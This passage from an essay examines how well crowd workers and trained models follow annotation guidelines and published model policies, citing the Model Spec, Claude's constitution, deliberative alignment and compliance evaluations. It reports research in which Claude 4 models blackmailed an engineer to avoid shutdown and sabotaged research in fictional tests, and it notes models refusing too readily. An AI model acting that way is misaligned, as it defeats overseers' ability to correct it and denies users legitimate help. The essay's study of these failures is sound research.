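| The third trainer had given an incomplete answer or misread a source | 13 |
| The question or its official answer had a real problem | 28 |

Wei and colleagues therefore estimate an error rate of about 3%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about one percentage point. Some of the remaining problems were subtle. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

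This is much stronger evidence of adherence than anything available for OpenAssistant or Dolly, though for a much easier kind of rule. Questions with short, fixed answers are simple to check, and OpenAI could discard any that caused disagreement. The same test wouldn't work for a rule about presenting common viewpoints fairly. But a classifier might have flagged an OpenAssistant volunteer's medical answer for lacking a disclaimer, and prompted the volunteer to add one before any reviewer saw it. Dolly's missing lists and OpenAssistant's misplaced prompts would have been even easier to catch.

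### What leaked instructions reveal

The large AI companies have since become less open about their workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found details of how OpenAI hired and prepared annotators for InstructGPT but nothing comparable for GPT-4 and later work. NVIDIA is an exception, having published its rating guidelines for HelpSteer3. Much of what outsiders know about other companies' recent instructions comes from documents that vendors failed to protect.

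Scale AI kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in public Google Docs. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google. Anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. In principle, a stranger could have changed a rule, and workers might have followed the new version without knowing.

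Another exposed file suggests that a vendor can set its own rules. The file, a Surge AI spreadsheet, listed websites that workers could or couldn't use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which quotes Business Insider's report, says that the list allowed Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* but barred the *New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge had made the list without its involvement or knowledge. If so, workers who followed the list could have been applying a policy that Anthropic had never approved.

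Exposed documents don't always show what workers did. Futurism describes a set of Surge AI safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, that covers subjects such as medical advice and hate speech. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. An outsider can't tell from the text alone which workers, if any, had to follow it.

Even when a rule clearly exists, people may disagree about whether it was enforced. Scale AI has said that it specifically told contractors not to use copyrighted material in certain tasks. According to Redact's *Meta and Scale AI Used Gig Workers to Scrape Your Social Media*, several workers disputed this and suggested that the instructions were unclear or inconsistently enforced. Redact's post is from a company blog and is only weak evidence. OpenAssistant had a similar problem, since a volunteer could miss a rule by never opening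 the page it was on, but outsiders can at least read what its volunteers wrote.

The work has also changed since InstructGPT, and from 2024 the business moved towards AI agents. According to the investment firm Contrary Research, Surge's specialists compare responses and also write rubrics, which are scorecards for judging a model's performance. A doctor writing a rubric might award a point for mentioning liver damage and deduct one for a wrong dose. The doctor is then writing rules as well as following them, and a mistake in the rubric could affect every response scored with it.

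### Policies for models and instructions for workers

Companies have become more open about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and the latest version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the update organises the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The update also adds guidance on using context and drops much of the detailed advice on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

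In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, which applies to its mainline, general-access Claude models but not to some specialised ones. The document is 84 pages long and names Claude as its primary audience (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic also uses the text directly in training, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, so some of the policy reaches the model without going through a human writer.

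Neither document is a set of contributor guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, including its employees and the public, and says it doesn't cover every internal policy distinction. A contractor choosing between two medical answers may need the kind of distinction it leaves out.

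A published policy lets outsiders judge whether a model behaves as the company intended. If the model doesn't, they can't tell whether the workers' instructions misrepresented the policy, the workers ignored their instructions or the training failed for another reason. OpenAI also aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, so some of the mismatch is deliberate. Contractors may still receive style advice, even though it was removed from the public document.

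Good examples are as hard to write for a model policy as for contributor guidelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples don't teach the reader what to do in a hard case, because several considerations all support the same answer. OpenAssistant's examples covered harder cases, especially the ones about suicide and wood burning, but didn't always follow the project's own rules.

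OpenAssistant used a single page as both its policy for the assistant and its instructions for volunteers. This was hard on the volunteers, who had to apply fairly general principles without the detail a vendor's manual might give. But it let outsiders compare the policy directly with the training data. No comparable link between policy and training data is public for the Model Spec or Claude's constitution.

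### The open projects beside InstructGPT

| | OpenAssistant | Dolly | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | LAION, with suggestions from volunteers | Databricks | OpenAI's researchers |
| Delivery | Web pages separate from the task screens | Short task descriptions with examples | Detailed instructions and a shared chat room |
| Training | None described | None described | Onboarding, after a screening test |
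| Checks | Three peer reviews per message, plus moderators | No review of finished records described | Measured agreement, but usually one contractor per comparison |
| Penalties | Lost points, deleted messages and bans | None described | None described |
| What an outsider can verify | The rules, the messages and many of the reviewers' labels | An outline of the rules and the finished records | The evaluation instructions and summary statistics, but not the training data |

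InstructGPT did the most to pass on and enforce its rules before people started work, but OpenAssistant did more afterwards, at least on paper. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe dismissing anyone from InstructGPT, though a contractor who wants more work has a reason to follow the rules even without a threat of dismissal.

### Do pay and supervision secure better adherence?

Supervision seems to help when it addresses a specific rule and lets writers correct their work. SimpleQA is the clearest example, and PLLuM's emails are another. The revision rounds in Super-NaturalInstructions suggest that feedback can work without a commercial contract.

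The evidence that pay alone helps is weaker. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset came from trained, paid contractors, yet it produced a worse reward model than OpenAssistant's data did. Anthropic's workers earned well above the minimum wage and still rewarded fake links. Paying per task can even encourage workers to break the rules, because those who skip fact-checking earn more per hour.

Most of these examples are old. Companies now hire doctors and programmers and can have models check every response as soon as someone submits it. These changes may well have greatly improved adherence to the rules. But the companies haven't published the instructions, responses and check results together, so outsiders can't verify any improvement.

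Outsiders can check some commercial data for adherence to its rules, though not InstructGPT's training data. Anthropic released enough of its comparisons for two independent groups to analyse them, and anyone can look for mistakes in SimpleQA. Nobody appears to have audited OpenAssistant for adherence, even though its data is open.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some data closed. Contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that users share their real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Publishing those conversations would harm the users. A company could instead give independent auditors confidential access to a random sample of its data, along with the instructions workers had when they wrote or judged each item. It could also publish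 examples its contractors wrote from scratch.

To test whether pay and supervision affect how well people follow the rules, researchers would need to give different groups the same rules. They could randomly assign people to write under OpenAssistant's guidelines unpaid, for pay, or for pay with feedback, and have auditors judge the replies without knowing which group wrote them. If 60% of replies in one group and 75% in another followed the guidelines, about 150 people per group, each writing one reply, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

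## Do models trained on this data follow the guidelines?

Nobody appears to have published a rule-by-rule test of models trained on the OpenAssistant or Dolly data. OpenAssistant's developers, Kilcher and colleagues, say that in their experiments the models' outputs showed "a high degree of consistency" with the guidelines. They don't say which prompts they used, how they judged the outputs or how often a model broke a rule, so the claim is just their impression. They also recommend the models only for academic research, because the models may behave unsafely.

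### What OpenAssistant's benchmarks tested

The paper's benchmarks measure abilities other than following the guidelines. One column averages seven tests of reading, common sense and school science, all with right or wrong answers. Another benchmark checks whether the model's code works. In a third, a language model judges which assistant answered better. The judge might notice a missing medical warning, but it uses its own criteria rather than OpenAssistant's guidelines.

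Scores on the seven tests also changed little. Training raised the score of Falcon, an open base model, from 72.29 to 74.04, while the score of Pythia, a smaller one, fell from 60.33 to 60.28.

An appendix comes closer to testing the rule on requests for an opinion. Kilcher and colleagues gave one of their models a set of political tests, sampled several answers to each question and took the most frequent. They found its leanings more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, but call the result very preliminary. A model following the rule would describe several views and decline to pick one, but the published result doesn't show how often the tested model did this.

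### Mixed results from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was a second way for OpenAssistant to teach its models the rules, because LAION had told rankers to penalise replies without adequate warnings. The results were mixed even on ordinary benchmarks. The table compares two versions of OpenAssistant's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | With reinforcement learning |
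|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Chess-style rating from a language-model judge | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI's general evaluations | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Writing working code | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If the ratings work as they do in chess, the judge would prefer the second version about 63% of the time. InstructGPT had improved more uniformly. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that their rankings explain part of the difference, because they trained their reward model on rankings of human-written replies but then used it to score replies from a model.

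People and models make different mistakes. A volunteer would rarely list the same book twice in a list of five, as Databricks' first Dolly model did, so the reward model had little chance to learn that this is bad. The same mismatch could affect how well models follow the guidelines. A reward model that has learned to score volunteers' disclaimers highly might also give a high score to a model's reply that contains a made-up dose followed by a disclaimer. Kilcher and colleagues planned to test their explanation by collecting rankings of their own models' replies.

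### The same base model on different data

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, made a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the same LLaMA models separately on 12 instruction datasets and on some mixtures, then gave all the results the same tests. These included:

- ToxiGen, which prompts a model to produce toxic language about particular groups.
- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception.
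- AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the model's responses with those of text-davinci-003.

The table gives percentages. Lower is better for toxicity and higher is better for the rest.

| Training data | Toxic, 7B model | Toxic, 13B model | Truthful and informative, 13B | Preferred by GPT-4, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 82.6 | 23.6 | not tested |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 78.9 | 32.9 | 13.7 |
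| OpenAssistant | 39.2 | 5.2 | 48.6 | 58.1 |
| Four human-written collections, including both | 51.8 | 76.9 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| ShareGPT (conversations with chatbots that users shared) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |

The difference in toxicity between Dolly and OpenAssistant fits the difference in their rules. OpenAssistant barred several kinds of harmful text and had moderators to remove it, while Databricks' published instructions don't mention harmful requests. But OpenAssistant's dataset also had more than twice as many examples as Dolly's, its responses were more than twice as long on average, and it may have contained more text from ChatGPT, any of which could have contributed to the difference in toxicity. The smaller OpenAssistant model still produced toxic text 39.2% of the time, so the result also depends heavily on the base model.

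A low toxicity score doesn't show whether a model refuses at the right times, because needless refusals and courteous answers both count as non-toxic. OpenAssistant's guidelines, however, prohibit dodging a question. Wang and colleagues found that larger models trained on text from OpenAI's models almost never produced toxic text, while ChatGPT did so 27.7% of the time. They suspect the models trained on that text had learned to refuse too readily.

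The other two tests also match the guidelines poorly. TruthfulQA's score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so "I don't know" scores zero, whereas OpenAssistant's rankers had to place it above a wrong answer. On AlpacaEval, a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its responses. OpenAssistant's large lead over Dolly may therefore be partly due to longer replies, even though OpenAssistant's guidelines asked for concise ones.

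Wang and colleagues' comparison gives some evidence about toxic language and popular falsehoods. Wang and colleagues didn't test for medical warnings or for balanced answers to requests for an opinion, so the comparison gives no evidence about OpenAssistant's more distinctive rules.

### How a rule gets lost

A model can fail to learn a rule because the data has too few examples of it. The number needed depends on the rule. PLLuM's developers corrected their models' email punctuation with fewer than 100 examples, but that rule is the same in every email. A rule about medical warnings may need more examples, because an adequate warning depends on the drug and the patient.

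Other training data can also outweigh the effect of the examples. Wang and colleagues' human-written mixture combined OpenAssistant and Dolly with two collections built from existing language tasks. The resulting 13-billion-parameter model was more toxic than three of the four models trained on a single dataset from the mixture. OpenAssistant provided only 14% of the mixture's examples but, because its replies are long, at least two-fifths of the response text. Even that share wasn't enough to preserve the low toxicity.

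Contradictory examples cause a different problem. Suppose 30% of the replies to medical questions contain a disclaimer, and nothing in the questions indicates which. If $p$ is the probability that the model adds one, this part of the training loss averages

$$-0.3\log p-0.7\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.3$. The model learns to add the disclaimer three times in ten. If the developer then makes it always choose the likelier option, it never adds one. A rule that a minority of volunteers follow could therefore vanish completely from the model's behaviour.

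Finally, the prompts may never call for a given rule. The clearest case is OpenAssistant, which banned requests that the assistant could only refuse. If prompters obeyed the ban, writers had no reason to write a flat refusal, and rankers had no such refusals to place above harmful answers.

The model would then have to generalise from other examples. The 5.2% toxicity figure suggests that this sometimes works, perhaps because the model learned a courteous manner from the volunteers. It may also have learned from refusals that entered the data when prompters broke the ban, or from ChatGPT's refusals. Generalisation seems to have been less reliable in NVIDIA's comparison of reward models, where training on OpenAssistant's data gave much worse safety results than training on HelpSteer2.

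Anthropic later found a similar gap in its own training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of the relevant training data was ordinary chat, but in the test the models acted on their own and used software tools. The researchers concluded that the models had reverted to what they learned in their original training, including ideas about AI from science fiction.

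### Training on the written policy

Developers can rely less on human examples by using the policy itself in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade responses against a list of specific rules and used the grades as rewards. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. They point out that imprecise instructions to annotators can make a model overcautious or judgmental, and that changing a policy may require expensive new labels. With their method, the developer can edit the rules instead.

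The model that Mu and colleagues trained still saw only the rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) goes further and teaches the model the text of the policy. OpenAI's reason is that models otherwise have to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", which is what the OpenAssistant and Dolly data required. The method works as follows:

1. OpenAI starts with a model that can reason in writing before it answers and has had no safety training.
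2. It places the relevant part of the policy before each safety-related prompt, and the model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A reward model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model has to learn the policy's content to reproduce the reasoning.
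5. In reinforcement learning, the reward model again uses the policy to score new answers.

People don't write demonstrations at any step. OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

A model can still learn a badly designed policy. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question when the user's purpose sounded innocent but refused to give the same information when the user sounded malicious. The paper's newer method adds a middle option, giving general guidance without operational details. Two years earlier, OpenAssistant's model answer about wood burning similarly explained the danger and left out the setup instructions.

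### Are reasons better than examples?

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on demonstrations with and without reasons. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three fictional tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 responses in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%.

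In another dataset, Claude advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Training on it worked about as well with far less text. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each response with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they didn't just memorise the documents.

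OpenAI had less success with stories and other documents about fictional AIs. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared two copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and the other on documents about AIs that behave badly. After both had learned to reason, they scored about the same on realistic tests, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The documents described invented scenarios and didn't teach the Spec itself, so this doesn't contradict the results for Anthropic's constitution, but it does suggest that the documents' content matters a great deal.

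### Measuring adherence clause by clause

Unlike OpenAssistant's guidelines, the newer policies have published measurements of how well models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their own developers' policies. The best result was an average of 84%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's constitution.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. For example, if a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the model must write one. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the last two scores are hard to tell apart.

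Guo and Wolfe warn that the percentages don't reflect how common or important each situation is, and the prompts include no deliberate tricks. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also got the highest score. The researchers checked the compliance notes against human judgements, which makes bias towards its own answers less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

The same method would work for OpenAssistant. A note for the ibuprofen question could require the reply to name a danger, mention that the assistant is a language model and recommend a professional. OpenAssistant's models and guidelines are public, so anyone could write several such prompts for each rule and publish the failure rates.

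### Problems with the rules themselves

Training on the policy avoids some of the problems that arose with volunteers. The rules are always in the model's prompt, whereas a volunteer could skip the page, and the developer can generate new examples when a rule changes. The same text guides every answer, which should reduce contradictions caused by people having read different amounts of it. But *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that a full set of safety rules may be long enough to harm the reasoning of some open models, so the researchers wrote a separate version for each category of risk.

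Models also interpret the same rules differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. The researchers gave three models from different companies OpenAI's full Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of the responses. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 across all three judges.

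In one disagreement over disclaimers, a user had asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the assistant gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the response as compliant. OpenAI's o3 rated it as breaking the rule on regulated advice, because the assistant neither said it wasn't a licensed professional nor recommended one. OpenAssistant's volunteers were also unsure which medical and legal questions needed a disclaimer.

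A policy may also be too vague to separate a good response from a mediocre one. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer forms of self-protection, while others only refused, but the judges rated all the responses as compliant.

Some requests seem to have no answer that follows every rule. OpenAI's five models all failed the compliance check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to conflicts within the Spec, such as between assuming good intentions and preventing harm. They designed the requests to be difficult, so such failures should be much rarer in ordinary use.

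OpenAI acknowledges that deliberative alignment isn't a complete solution and that training can't cover every situation. The method still needs safety-related prompts. If OpenAssistant had used this method but still banned requests that force a refusal, the model could have learned the wording of the rules without practising deciding to refuse.

Outsiders still depend largely on what companies choose to publish. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence about both how models behave and how developers try to make them follow their policies.

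A bad rule can do more harm when a model follows it more closely. Many volunteers would probably have left the disclaimer off an answer to "What does the pancreas do?", and a model trained on their answers would have learned to do the same. A model trained to apply the guidelines exactly would add the disclaimer every time.
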